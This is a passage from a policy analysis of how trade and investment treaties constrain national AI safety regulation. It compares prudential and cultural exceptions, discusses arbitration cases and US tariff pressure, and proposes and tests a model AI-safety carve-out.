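The prudential exception in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the USMCA replaced, was Article 1410. As Martin and Mercurio quote it, the article protected "reasonable measures for prudential reasons", and it listed examples much like those in the GATS. The word "reasonable" made it narrower than the GATS carve-out, at least in its wording.

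Mexico invoked the article against Fireman's Fund, an American insurer that had bought $50 million of dollar bonds from a Mexican financial group. When the group got into trouble in the late 1990s, the authorities helped Mexican holders of similar peso bonds recover their money but did not help Fireman's Fund. The tribunal criticised this unequal treatment in its 2006 award but dismissed the claim because the treatment was not an expropriation, so the prudential exception did not decide the case.

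Mexico won because of a separate limit in NAFTA's financial services chapter, which let investors sue over expropriation and a few other matters but not over national treatment or the minimum standard of treatment. Fireman's Fund had a good discrimination argument but no right to bring that claim. Colombia would have won outright under the same limit, since Eco Oro succeeded only on the minimum standard.

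Limiting the claims that investors may bring is therefore at least as useful to a regulator as a well-worded exception. But a company that has suffered discrimination must then ask its own government to take up the complaint, and a small company may not persuade it.

### The tobacco clause

Two tobacco cases gave governments a reason to go further than treaty exceptions. Philip Morris used investment treaties to challenge Uruguay's health warnings and Australia's plain packaging. It lost both cases, but each took years, and other governments could see that similar laws might be expensive to defend.

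Article 29.5 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, lets a state "elect to deny the benefits" of investor–state arbitration for claims that challenge its tobacco control measures. The eleven remaining countries kept the article in the CPTPP after the United States withdrew. A state can make this choice in advance or after a company has sued, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The state does not have to show that its measure is necessary, or even that it works.

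This solves the *Eco Oro* problem because no tribunal gets as far as considering compensation. It doesn't protect the measure from other governments, which can still bring a dispute under the treaty. That division seems sensible because a government has to weigh a complaint against its wider interests and knows that its own health laws may be challenged next.

Such a clause would be harder to write for AI. The CPTPP defines a tobacco control measure by the production, sale and use of tobacco products, which are easy to identify. An "AI safety measure" could be a licence for a dangerous model, a rule about electricity for data centres, or a tax that a minister describes as a safety levy. Investors would want someone to check whether a measure qualified, which would bring back a little of the litigation that the clause is meant to avoid.

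### A refused licence and a local data centre

Suppose a foreign developer has built data centres in the state with the sample licensing law, and the regulator refuses to license its newest model. The data centres count as an investment, so the developer can probably sue if its home country has a treaty with the state. A developer from a country without a treaty might also be able to sue by holding its data centres through a company in a country that has one. In *Eco Oro*, Colombia argued that investors from outside Canada owned and controlled the company, but the tribunal read "own" to mean owning all the shares and found no proof of control.

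An American developer cannot bring an investor–state claim against Canada, because the USMCA does not provide for such arbitration between the two countries. It allowed claims over old investments for a transitional period, which has ended.

The expropriation claim would be weak under a typical treaty because the developer still owns the buildings and chips and can use them for older models or rent them to others. It also never had a right to release the model, whereas Eco Oro held a concession that the tribunal treated as including the right to mine. The claim would be stronger if the state withdrew a licence it had already granted.

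Fair treatment claims are the greater danger, and much depends on what officials said before the developer built. Governments compete for data centres by offering cheap land, tax relief and fast connections to the grid. If an industry minister promises that the country will welcome the developer's best models while the AI regulator prepares to refuse them, the state will be in a position much like Colombia's.

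| What happened | Developer's best claim | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| It built after the licensing law took effect, without any promises | Unfair handling of its application | Low, if the regulator followed its own procedure |
| It built earlier, after a minister promised that it could release its models | Broken assurance | Wasted spending, and perhaps lost profits |
| The regulator left its application undecided for years | Arbitrary delay, as in *Eco Oro* | Losses that it can trace to the delay |
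| The regulator withdrew a licence without new evidence | Unfair treatment, and possibly expropriation | High, because past sales show what the licence was worth |

The sums could vary widely. In a hypothetical case, the data centres cost $2 billion and are worth $1.7 billion without the new model, a loss of about $300 million. If the developer expected the model to earn $1 billion a year in the country, a claim for five years' lost income would be many times larger, even after deducting costs.

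To recover lost profits, the developer would have to prove that it would have received the licence. Eco Oro failed at this stage, and an AI developer could find the proof just as difficult. If the regulator refused because nobody could tell whether the model was safe, the developer can't easily show that a fair regulator would have approved it. The uncertainty that weakens the state's defence under an exception therefore helps the state when the tribunal calculates damages. The state loses this advantage if the regulator licensed a comparable model from another developer.

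The state can reduce its exposure to compensation claims through simple measures that don't require a new treaty. It should write into every data centre permit that the permit does not imply permission to release any model. The regulator should decide on each release by a fixed date, and while a decision is pending, the state should suspend its own demands on the developer, such as a deadline for further investment.

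### Canada's cultural exemption

Canada has long wanted to protect its publishers, broadcasters and film-makers from American competition. Article 32.6 of the USMCA excludes most Canadian measures on cultural industries from the agreement, continuing an arrangement from the 1988 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States. Because these measures are excluded, Canada does not have to prove that they are necessary or free of discrimination.

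But the same article lets the United States respond with a measure of "equivalent commercial effect" if the Canadian measure would have broken the agreement without the exemption. The United States needs no ruling before it acts. If a Canadian rule cost American film companies $200 million a year, Washington could put tariffs of roughly that value on Canadian timber. Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, says the exemption can only go so far because the Americans can retaliate automatically (Karadeglija, 2026, *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*).

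An AI exclusion with the same condition would let Canada keep the sample law, but Canada would lose trade through retaliation. The loss could be large, because AI sales may soon be much larger than film sales. A WTO exception is better for the regulating state, because a state that successfully invokes it owes no compensation.

The arrangement still has some advantages for a government that is certain it wants the law. It avoids litigation about scientific evidence, and the word "equivalent" gives Canada a basis for objecting to retaliation out of proportion to the loss. It may also be easier to negotiate, because the exporting country gives up less. The condition mainly discourages laws that the government doesn't think are worth the money. That could include some good precautionary laws, since voters notice a tariff on timber more readily than a disaster that a law prevented.

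### The missing appeal stage at the WTO

WTO rules are supposed to make governments wait for a ruling before they retaliate. But the WTO has no appeal judges in office, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did over its steel tariffs.

The vacancy could help or hurt the state with the sample law. If that state lost before a panel, it could appeal, and the complaining state would never get authorisation to suspend its commitments. If the panel instead accepted that the licensing law was necessary, the complaining state could appeal and block the ruling, leaving other governments with no settled precedent to rely on when drafting their own laws.

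To get around the vacancy, the EU, China, Canada, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. A 2021 EU regulation also allows the EU to retaliate when a country outside this arrangement blocks a ruling by appealing it while no one can hear the appeal. The tactic therefore works best between two states outside the arrangement, or against a complainant without enough economic weight to retaliate alone.

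The United States belongs to neither group in practice. It stays outside the arrangement, and its laws and the size of its market let it act without a WTO ruling. A small country can do little in return, because suspending its commitments towards the United States would hurt its own consumers more than American exporters.

### American pressure outside the treaties

In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, legislation or regulations. CSIS describes this as part of a campaign against rules such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open up to competitors, and its Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. CSIS also reports that the pressure included visa restrictions on five Europeans, whom it describes as officials who helped draft the laws. Only one of them, the former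 European commissioner Thierry Breton, had been an official. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

The EU made some concessions on trade but not on its platform laws. In July 2025, the EU and the United States agreed at Turnberry, Scotland, to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In a joint statement in August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that its platform laws were not up for negotiation. With this wording, each government can tell its public that it conceded nothing, and Washington can raise the issue again.

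Pressure has worked better on smaller economies. According to CSIS, Indonesia, at about $1.4 trillion, was the largest economy to accept the American clauses on digital rules in a binding deal by early 2026. Brazil kept its bill on digital markets despite an American investigation into its trade practices. This may be because a large market gives a country more to bargain with, although the countries also differ in how much they wanted the rules. Smaller states might do better by adopting similar AI laws together. Verheul also thinks Canada would gain strength by working with allies.

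The US Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under emergency powers, but the president can still impose tariffs under other statutes. Section 301 of the Trade Act allows them in response to foreign practices that Washington considers unfair, and Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows them against countries that discriminate against American commerce. *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, a trade consultant's newsletter, reports that Canada already faces new tariffs under Section 338 (Lowe, 2026). An exception in a trade agreement does not stop the president from using these statutes, but it lets the other country argue that the tariffs breach the agreement.

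Uncertainty about a trade agreement can also put pressure on its members. AFP's *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form* (2026) reports that the United States refused to extend the USMCA. Companies therefore can't count on the agreement beyond 2036, or even until then if a member leaves sooner. Lowe says Washington is using the remaining time to seek stricter conditions, particularly on how much of a product must come from North America. The dispute is mostly about cars and Chinese factories in Mexico, not AI rules, but it gives Washington more leverage if it later wants to object to an AI rule.

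### AI rules and platform rules

Most of the evidence of American pressure concerns platforms and digital taxes. The tariff threats covered digital regulation in general, the visa restrictions concerned online content, and the arguments with Brazil and South Korea were about competition between platforms. None of this shows that Washington would impose tariffs over a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities.

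Some pressure is aimed at AI rules specifically. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. American trade associations have asked for treaty limits on access to model weights, and the source code clauses in the new bilateral deals would obstruct some inspections. The EU still began enforcing its duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, which suggests that a large market has been able to withstand this pressure so far.

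Platform laws make American companies change profitable business models, and the benefits go partly to competitors. A safety test takes a developer some money and time, but it need not send customers to competitors, and some American developers want their own government to require one. If it did, the US government would find it awkward to punish another country for a similar law. The sample law's 90-day wait is more likely to draw retaliation than its tests, because it could slow American companies as they compete with each other and with China.

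Verheul points out that in both cases it is hard to design a policy Washington won't call discriminatory, because so many of the largest digital companies are American. A regulator can weaken that charge by keeping its AI law separate from digital taxes and platform bills. If one statute covers dangerous models, advertising revenue and payments to news publishers, an American official who cares only about the revenue will have a reason to attack the whole law.

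## Wording an AI safety carve-out and testing it

A carve-out cannot stop the United States from imposing tariffs under its own statutes, but the carve-out's wording can determine the outcome of a case before a panel. Negotiators who want a carve-out for AI safety can borrow from several texts. The first five in this table concern finance, and the last two concern data.

| Text | How closely the measure must serve its aim | Protection against abuse |
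|---|---|---|
| GATS annex, 1994 | "For prudential reasons" | No use "as a means of avoiding" commitments |
| EU–Singapore free trade agreement, 2018 | "Reasonable", and no more burdensome than necessary | No arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination; no disguised restriction on trade |
| Canada–Czech Republic investment treaty, 2012 | "Reasonable" | None beyond that word |
| Canada's model investment treaty, 2021 | Same as the GATS | Same as the GATS |
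| Barbee and Lester's redraft, 2014 | Same as the GATS | No arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement, data protection, 2026 | Whatever the state "deems appropriate" | The state's law must offer generally available ways to transfer data |
| Text proposed by members of Congress, 2025 | "To achieve a legitimate public policy objective" | No arbitrary discrimination, but the complaining state has to prove it |

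### What the existing texts offer

The EU–Singapore free trade agreement has the strictest of these clauses. tralac thinks its wording could lead a tribunal to ask whether a measure is the least restrictive way of achieving its aim, while the GATS wording only requires that the measure serve the aim. tralac adds that the stricter test may just write into the treaty what good regulators do anyway. That is reasonable for banking, where supervisors have decades of experience with what capital rules cost and achieve. An AI regulator cannot yet show that a 90-day wait is the least burdensome way to make models safer, so it would find the same test much harder to meet.

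The EU and Singapore have since agreed a looser prudential clause for digital trade. It appears in the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), which entered into force on 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). The clause returns to the two-sentence wording of the GATS. The new treaty replaces the older one's articles on data and electronic commerce but not its prudential clause, so both clauses now bind the EU and Singapore. If Singapore limited the AI systems that European banks may use for lending, the limit might be safe under the digital agreement and still fail the necessity test in the older treaty. An AI carve-out that covered only one treaty or chapter would leave the same gap.

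Canada has also moved towards the GATS wording. Its treaty with the Czech Republic allowed only "reasonable" prudential measures. Its later template, Global Affairs Canada's *2021 Model FIPA* (2021), replaces that word with the anti-avoidance sentence, which is also vague.

Barbee and Lester keep the first sentence of the GATS clause but replace the anti-avoidance sentence with words from the chapeau of the general exceptions, because panels have long experience with those words. Panels would probably apply the existing case law on them too, so an exemption like the one Brazil gave to tyres from neighbouring countries could defeat the defence. Barbee and Lester also want to clarify that the exception covers risks to the whole financial system, but their draft repeats the GATS examples unchanged. People drafting an AI carve-out could easily leave its scope unclear too, by assuming that everyone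 reads "safety" as they do.

The text in the November 2025 letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal would let a state restrict data flows for any legitimate public policy objective. A footnote creates a presumption that the measure meets the conditions until someone shows otherwise, so the defending state, rather than the complaining state, would win when the evidence is evenly balanced. The complaining state could realistically rebut the presumption by pointing to unequal treatment, whereas Public Citizen's 2010 proposal for finance would have required it to disprove another government's intentions. But the letter's text omits the usual ban on disguised restrictions, so a protectionist rule that treated everyone alike would be hard to challenge.

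The letter also proposes narrowing the treaty's rule on digital products, so that a law treating domestic and foreign products alike would breach it only if the law's "predominant intent" was to protect domestic ones. The sample licensing law's threshold would then probably not breach the rule, and the state would need no exception to it. But a government could also protect its own firms as long as it hid its motives well.

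The EU has protected its privacy laws more thoroughly than its banking rules. Its older agreement with Singapore allowed safeguards for personal data only if the parties did not use them to circumvent the treaty. FFII, a European digital rights group, objected that this condition undermined a safeguard that was already hard to enforce. The new agreement drops the condition. Each side may adopt whatever data protection measures it "deems appropriate" if its law provides ways of transferring data "under conditions of general application". That requirement would suit AI quite well, because the state must offer a route open to everyone but can decide how demanding that route is.

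### An exception that already names AI

The EU–Singapore digital agreement also mentions AI safety directly. Its rules on data flows have an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, and a footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among them. A state that relies on this exception must still avoid arbitrary discrimination and restrict data flows no more than necessary. If Singapore made developers keep copies of their model weights in the country, it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would protect the weights from theft.

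The source code clause gives regulators more room. Authorities may demand access "either prior to or following" a sale, for an investigation, inspection or examination that enforces a law with a legitimate aim, which may be AI safety. The clause omits the word "specific", and it is this word that makes routine testing doubtful under the USMCA. Conformity assessment bodies may also demand access, and the agreement defines them to include private organisations exercising delegated government powers. The sample law's independent evaluators would therefore qualify if the state formally gave them the task and they protected the code from disclosure. The clause mentions neither algorithms nor weights, so it probably does not restrict a demand for weights alone.

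EDRi (2025), a European digital rights network, still lists such clauses among the barriers to software oversight and says their exceptions allow access only in theory. This seems too pessimistic about the Singapore text, which resolves most of the objections to the American one. The larger gap is in services, because the agreement leaves electronically delivered services under the older treaty's services chapter, which has its own exceptions. If the sample law's regulator refused a licence and the refusal breached a market access commitment, the footnote on AI would not excuse it.

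The treaty also has an article in which both sides "reaffirm their right to regulate". The trade law blog post *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2024) casts doubt on whether such articles have much effect, and predicts that panels will struggle with the many small differences between digital trade agreements. Both are reasons to write an AI exception as an operative rule and to keep its wording the same from one treaty to the next.

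### The Oxford proposal

In their 2024 Oxford policy brief, Jones and colleagues offer a fallback in case the UK insists on keeping source code clauses. They would define source code narrowly and allow access for any assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court, so private auditors would qualify when they do this work. They also suggest a broader regulatory carve-out modelled on the EU's treatment of personal data. Their example is the EU's agreement with New Zealand, under which each side may take the measures it deems appropriate to protect personal data, and nothing in the agreement affects that protection.

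Open-ended wording would spare negotiators from rewriting the exception each time regulators found a new way to inspect AI systems. A list of permitted methods written in 2018 could hardly have mentioned tests for whether a model behaves differently when someone is watching it.

The comparison with personal data is imperfect, however, because the EU already had a data protection law, so trading partners knew roughly what it would do with its freedom. Few countries have an AI safety law, so a partner that let a country adopt whatever rules it "deems appropriate" would usually be accepting rules that have not been written. That wording is also close to a self-judging clause, and it would protect a rule meant to help a domestic company almost as well as a genuine safety rule.

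The brief also proposes that treaties oblige the parties to "uphold and respect the right to regulate", including the right to address harms from AI. This is stronger than reaffirming the right, but it does not excuse any particular breach. A panel would probably use it to interpret other provisions rather than accept it as a defence.

### A model clause

The following clause is the author's own draft. No government or organisation has proposed it.

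1. Despite any other provision of this Agreement except those on customs duties, a Party may adopt or maintain a measure for AI safety reasons.
2. A measure is for AI safety reasons if its design can contribute to preventing serious harm to people from the development, release or use of an AI system. Such harm includes help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and loss of human control over an AI system. The Party need not show that the measure is necessary.
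3. If the evidence does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, a Party may act on the relevant information it has. It shall state what information is missing, seek that information, and review the measure at least once a year. In an emergency it may act first and provide the statement within 30 days.
4. A Party shall not treat another Party's AI systems or suppliers less favourably than any others that pose a comparable risk. Unequal effects that follow from differences in risk do not breach this paragraph. A measure that distinguishes between countries must let any supplier show that its own system is safe enough.
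5. This Article does not protect a provision whose main purpose is to shield domestic suppliers from competition. The rest of the measure keeps its protection.
6. The Party that took the measure must prove that it has met paragraphs 2 and 3. The complaining Party must prove a breach of paragraph 4 or 5. A panel shall not count missing information against a Party if the supplier withheld it.
7. Each Party chooses its own level of protection. A panel decides all other questions, and at least one member must have experience in evaluating AI systems. Before a panel or investment tribunal hears the case, the Parties' AI safety agencies have 120 days to agree whether this Article applies. Their agreement is binding.
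8. A measure that this Article protects does not breach this Agreement, and nobody may claim compensation for it unless the Party has taken ownership of an investor's property.
9. No Party may retaliate against a measure unless a panel has found that this Article does not protect it.
10. This Article does not narrow any other exception, in this Agreement or elsewhere.

### What each choice gains and costs

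The first paragraph covers almost the whole treaty because an AI law can breach several chapters at once. Tests affect services, access to code affects digital trade, and a training ban affects investors. The United States–Korea agreement instead lists the chapters that its financial exception covers, which is more precise but leaves the state unprotected in any chapter the drafters forget. Trading partners will bargain harder over wide coverage. Leaving out customs duties should reassure them a little, since no government could justify a duty on foreign models as a safety measure. A regulator that needs money for testing could still charge fees.

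The definition in paragraph 2 gives exporters a rough idea of what they are agreeing to excuse, and the word "includes" leaves room for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. But the definition does not cover some real harms. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants probably does not cause "serious harm" in this sense, so a state that regulated it would have to rely on the ordinary exceptions.

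"Can contribute" is close to the 2015 panel's reading of "for", and the last sentence of the paragraph rules out a necessity test. The drawback is that burdensome rules with small benefits survive. An exporter who knows a cheaper way to achieve the same safety can suggest it, but the regulator is free to ignore it.

The rule on precaution lets a regulator act before it can assess a danger properly, and the yearly review stops it from citing a lack of knowledge indefinitely. A review takes staff, though, and a small regulator might do it badly or be tempted to grant the licence instead. A longer interval would help the regulator but do little to protect developers who replace their models every few months. The allowance for emergencies draws on the clause on balance-of-payments crises in Canada's treaty with the Czech Republic, which requires a state to tell its partner at once and present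 a timetable for lifting its restrictions.

The discrimination test depends on comparable risk, so a threshold that mainly affects American companies is acceptable if it reflects the danger. The test is more predictable than a ban on "avoiding" commitments, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. But it requires comparing the risks of two AI models, which is difficult even for experts. A court-ordered exemption would also fail if the exempted model was as dangerous as those still covered, as Brazil's exemptions did.

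Paragraph 5 replaces the anti-avoidance sentence. It is meant to catch rules that treat everyone alike but exist mainly to protect local firms, such as a waiting period that gives them time to catch up. Governments seldom leave proof of such a purpose, so the paragraph will miss some cases. It also drops the GATS wording most governments are used to, and they might ask why.

*The burden of proof* is split because each side should prove what it is in a position to know. The regulator knows why it acted and what evidence it had, while the exporting country's companies know how their models compare with the local ones. This split gives regulators less protection than the congressional text, which presumes that the measure complies in every respect. It also addresses the problem the EU had with the hormone MGA, when the other side's companies held the studies. A developer might object that a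 regulator could demand endless data and then blame the developer for withholding some, so a panel would have to decide whether the demands were reasonable.

The clause lets the state decide how much risk to accept and leaves nearly everything else to a panel. A fully self-judging clause would give more protection to good and bad laws alike. Talks between the two safety agencies might settle some disputes, but they delay the rest by four months, and a country without such an agency would first have to create or name one.

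Paragraph 8 responds to the *Eco Oro* ruling, in which the tribunal allowed compensation claims even for measures that an exception covered. Canada's 2021 model treaty has a narrower solution, which allows only governments, not investors, to bring disputes over its ban on forced transfers of source code. Paragraph 8 goes further and places the whole loss on the developer, even if it built data centres in reliance on an official's promise. As a result, some companies will invest less or ask for the promise in a contract.

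The ban on retaliation makes the clause more valuable than Canada's cultural exemption, which lets Canada keep its law but allows the United States to respond in kind. The ban will be the hardest paragraph to get Washington to accept, and it can't stop a government from breaking the treaty. A small state might reasonably give it up in exchange for the other nine paragraphs.

### Five laws under both texts

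The comparison assumes that a treaty copies the GATS wording but replaces "prudential reasons" with "AI safety reasons", and that panels follow the 2015 interpretation.

| Law | GATS wording, adapted to AI | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sample licensing law | Mostly passes; the 90-day wait is doubtful | Passes if refusals have review dates; the wait needs a stated use |
| Ban on training beyond a threshold | Probably passes, but investors may claim compensation | Passes without compensation |
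| Emergency suspension after an incident | Passes | Passes |
| Import ban on AI services from uncertified countries | Uncertain | Passes only if individual developers can qualify |
| Sham rule for a national champion | Might pass | Fails |

#### The sample licensing law

The tests and the capability threshold pass under both texts. The model clause is stricter about refusals based on incomplete evidence, because it requires the regulator to name the missing information and review each refusal within a year. The sample law allows both steps but does not require them, so the state should add those requirements. The 90-day wait remains weak under both texts unless the evaluators use it to study the released AI model.

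The model clause protects access to source code because it overrides the source code clause and nearly every other provision. The adapted GATS text also overrides the source code clause if both are in the same treaty, since it applies "notwithstanding any other provisions".

#### A ban on training beyond a threshold

Suppose the state bans training a model on its territory with more than 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold in the EU AI Act. It is unclear whether this would breach a trade commitment, because market access rules do not cover limits on a supplier's inputs. But a foreign company that had built data centres for such training would have an obvious complaint under an investment treaty.

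The ban has a plausible link to safety, since a model that nobody trains cannot escape control or be stolen. Its weakness would be a gap like the one in Argentina's list. If models trained elsewhere with the same amount of computing power are on sale in the state, the ban does little to protect people from misuse. The state should either cover those models too or say that it is worried about accidents during training itself. With either change, the ban probably passes under both texts.

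If an investment treaty used the GATS wording, a tribunal could follow *Eco Oro* and order compensation, but the model clause rules this out. The clause also requires a yearly review if the state can't properly assess the danger of models that don't yet exist, which is useful because computing thresholds go out of date.

#### An emergency suspension

Suppose an attacker uses a foreign model to shut down a hospital's network, and the regulator suspends the model the same day. The regulator also suspends two similar models for 30 days while it checks whether they could do the same. Both texts should protect these orders easily. The model clause gives the regulator 30 days to explain what it does not know, so it does not have to write a legal justification during the emergency.

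The suspension breaches the discrimination test if the regulator leaves alone a local model that is about as capable. The regulator may have a good reason for treating the two models differently, such as that the local developer had already blocked the kind of request the attacker used. It should record that reason at the time.

#### An import ban based on certification

If the state admits AI services only from countries it has certified as regulating AI adequately, it breaches its most-favoured-nation obligation. The measure resembles the original American shrimp ban, which also depended on certifying countries.

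The state has a serious argument for certifying countries. Its own evaluators can test a finished model, but only the home government can supervise training inside a foreign laboratory and check that nobody has stolen the weights. A panel applying the GATS wording would look at whether certification follows real differences in supervision. If the state certified a country merely for promising to legislate, it would lose as Argentina did. If the certificates were accurate, the ban would probably pass the test in the first sentence, and the result would then depend on the second sentence, which no tribunal has interpreted.

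Under the model clause, the ban fails as written because a developer from an uncertified country has no way to qualify. The state could fix this if it let such a developer qualify by admitting outside inspectors to its laboratory. The state would also have to meet its own standard, so it couldn't exclude foreign models for lack of government supervision of training unless it supervised training at home.

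#### A sham safety rule

Suppose a state has one large AI developer and passes a law that admits only models from companies that have served its ministries for five years without a serious incident. The law does not mention nationality, and its preamble is entirely about public safety, but only that developer qualifies.

The rule could survive the first sentence of the adapted GATS text, because a clean record is some evidence of safety. The complaining state would then have to rely on the anti-avoidance sentence. It would probably succeed if it found a memo or speech revealing an intent to avoid commitments. Without such evidence, the result would depend on how the panel read "avoiding" and who bore the burden of proof.

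The rule fails the model clause even without evidence of motive. The law excludes a foreign developer that has served its own government for five years without an incident, although that developer poses a comparable risk. The complaining state has to prove this, but a developer's record abroad is fairly easy to document.

A more careful government could get past the model clause. If its national champion's AI model is somewhat less capable than the foreign ones, it could set the threshold just above that model and justify the law by the difference in capability. The panel would have to decide whether the difference in risk was real. If it was, the law would improve safety as well as favor the champion, and a clause that prohibited it would also prohibit thresholds set in good faith.

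### Exporters' fear of abuse

Countries that export AI services have good reason to resist even the model clause. It removes the necessity test, on which they have won most often, and requires them to prove discrimination by governments that control the records. Reciprocity would do little to restrain a state with no AI industry. Exporters also benefit from the low success rate of the general exceptions, because it makes governments think carefully before they restrict trade.

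Limiting the clause to serious harm to people, rather than every harm that a government associates with AI, partly answers the objection, as does the rule on comparable risk. Exporters could also ask for a date on which to reconsider the clause. The EU–Singapore digital agreement requires the parties to assess within three years how their rules on data flows are working, and an AI carve-out could have a similar provision. Regulators would have less certainty, but a partner is more likely to accept a clause that it can reopen.

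The United States would not necessarily oppose an exception either. If Congress passed a licensing law along the lines Amodei has proposed, the United States could itself need the exception when China or the EU complained.

### What a special clause implies about other rules

When a treaty expressly protects one thing, lawyers often infer that it does not protect what it leaves out. The *Eco Oro* tribunal reasoned this way when it compared the exception with a more explicit annex. If a new treaty protects measures against AI-assisted weapons, a panel might conclude that the parties chose not to protect rules on chatbots for children. It might also conclude that older treaties without such a clause do not protect AI laws.

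Paragraph 10 is meant to prevent this. The EU–Singapore digital agreement has a similar footnote, which preserves the other exceptions and each party's right to use them. Such a sentence should work well within its own treaty but is weaker for other treaties, because it does not bind countries that never agreed to it. Clarifying the existing treaties as well would be safer but needs every party's consent.

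The risk seems real but modest. The existing exceptions protect AI laws so uncertainly that regulators have little to lose, and a state that expects to legislate on AI soon would probably gain more from the new clause.

### Leaving AI out of commitments

A state that doesn't agree to a source code clause needs no exception to it, and its regulators avoid disputes over what "specific" means and who counts as an auditor. According to Jones and colleagues, New Zealand stopped negotiating source code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the clause in the CPTPP did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms.

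Negotiators can also exclude a whole subject. The EU–Singapore digital agreement does not apply to audiovisual services, and Canada's model treaty does not apply to cultural industries. An exclusion for AI would be harder to draft, because banks, hospitals and car makers all use AI, and excluding every service that uses it would leave the treaty covering very little. An exclusion for general-purpose models above a certain capability would be more manageable, although somebody would have to keep the threshold up to date.

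Some evidence suggests that making AI provisions binding adds little to their effect on trade. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel studied 537 provisions relevant to AI, about 40% of them non-binding, in 137 trade agreements. In sectors that use a lot of AI, binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade and non-binding ones with about 12%. Non-binding provisions seemed especially useful for data flows and for newer subjects such as common technical standards. Governments could therefore cooperate on AI standards without promising anything that a panel can enforce.

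The result should be read with some caution because the study measures digital trade rules more than AI rules. It covers agreements up to 2022, and the provisions it counts include bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions and rules on data protection. It also compares binding provisions with non-binding ones, and a country that refuses to discuss AI at all has neither. Agreements with many digital provisions usually open trade in other ways too, and those effects are hard to separate.

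Refusing commitments has other drawbacks. A state that makes no commitments on AI can't hold its partners to any, so its own developers have less protection abroad. It also can't offer the commitments that Washington now asks for in return for limits on tariffs. And refusing new commitments leaves in place those that states have already made under the GATS, which they can withdraw only by offering compensation.

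A country negotiating a new agreement would still probably do better to leave out the source code clause, and any market access promise for the most capable models, than to accept them with even a good carve-out, because it would then have no defence to prove. The carve-out is more useful to countries already bound by such promises, and to those whose partners will not sign without them.
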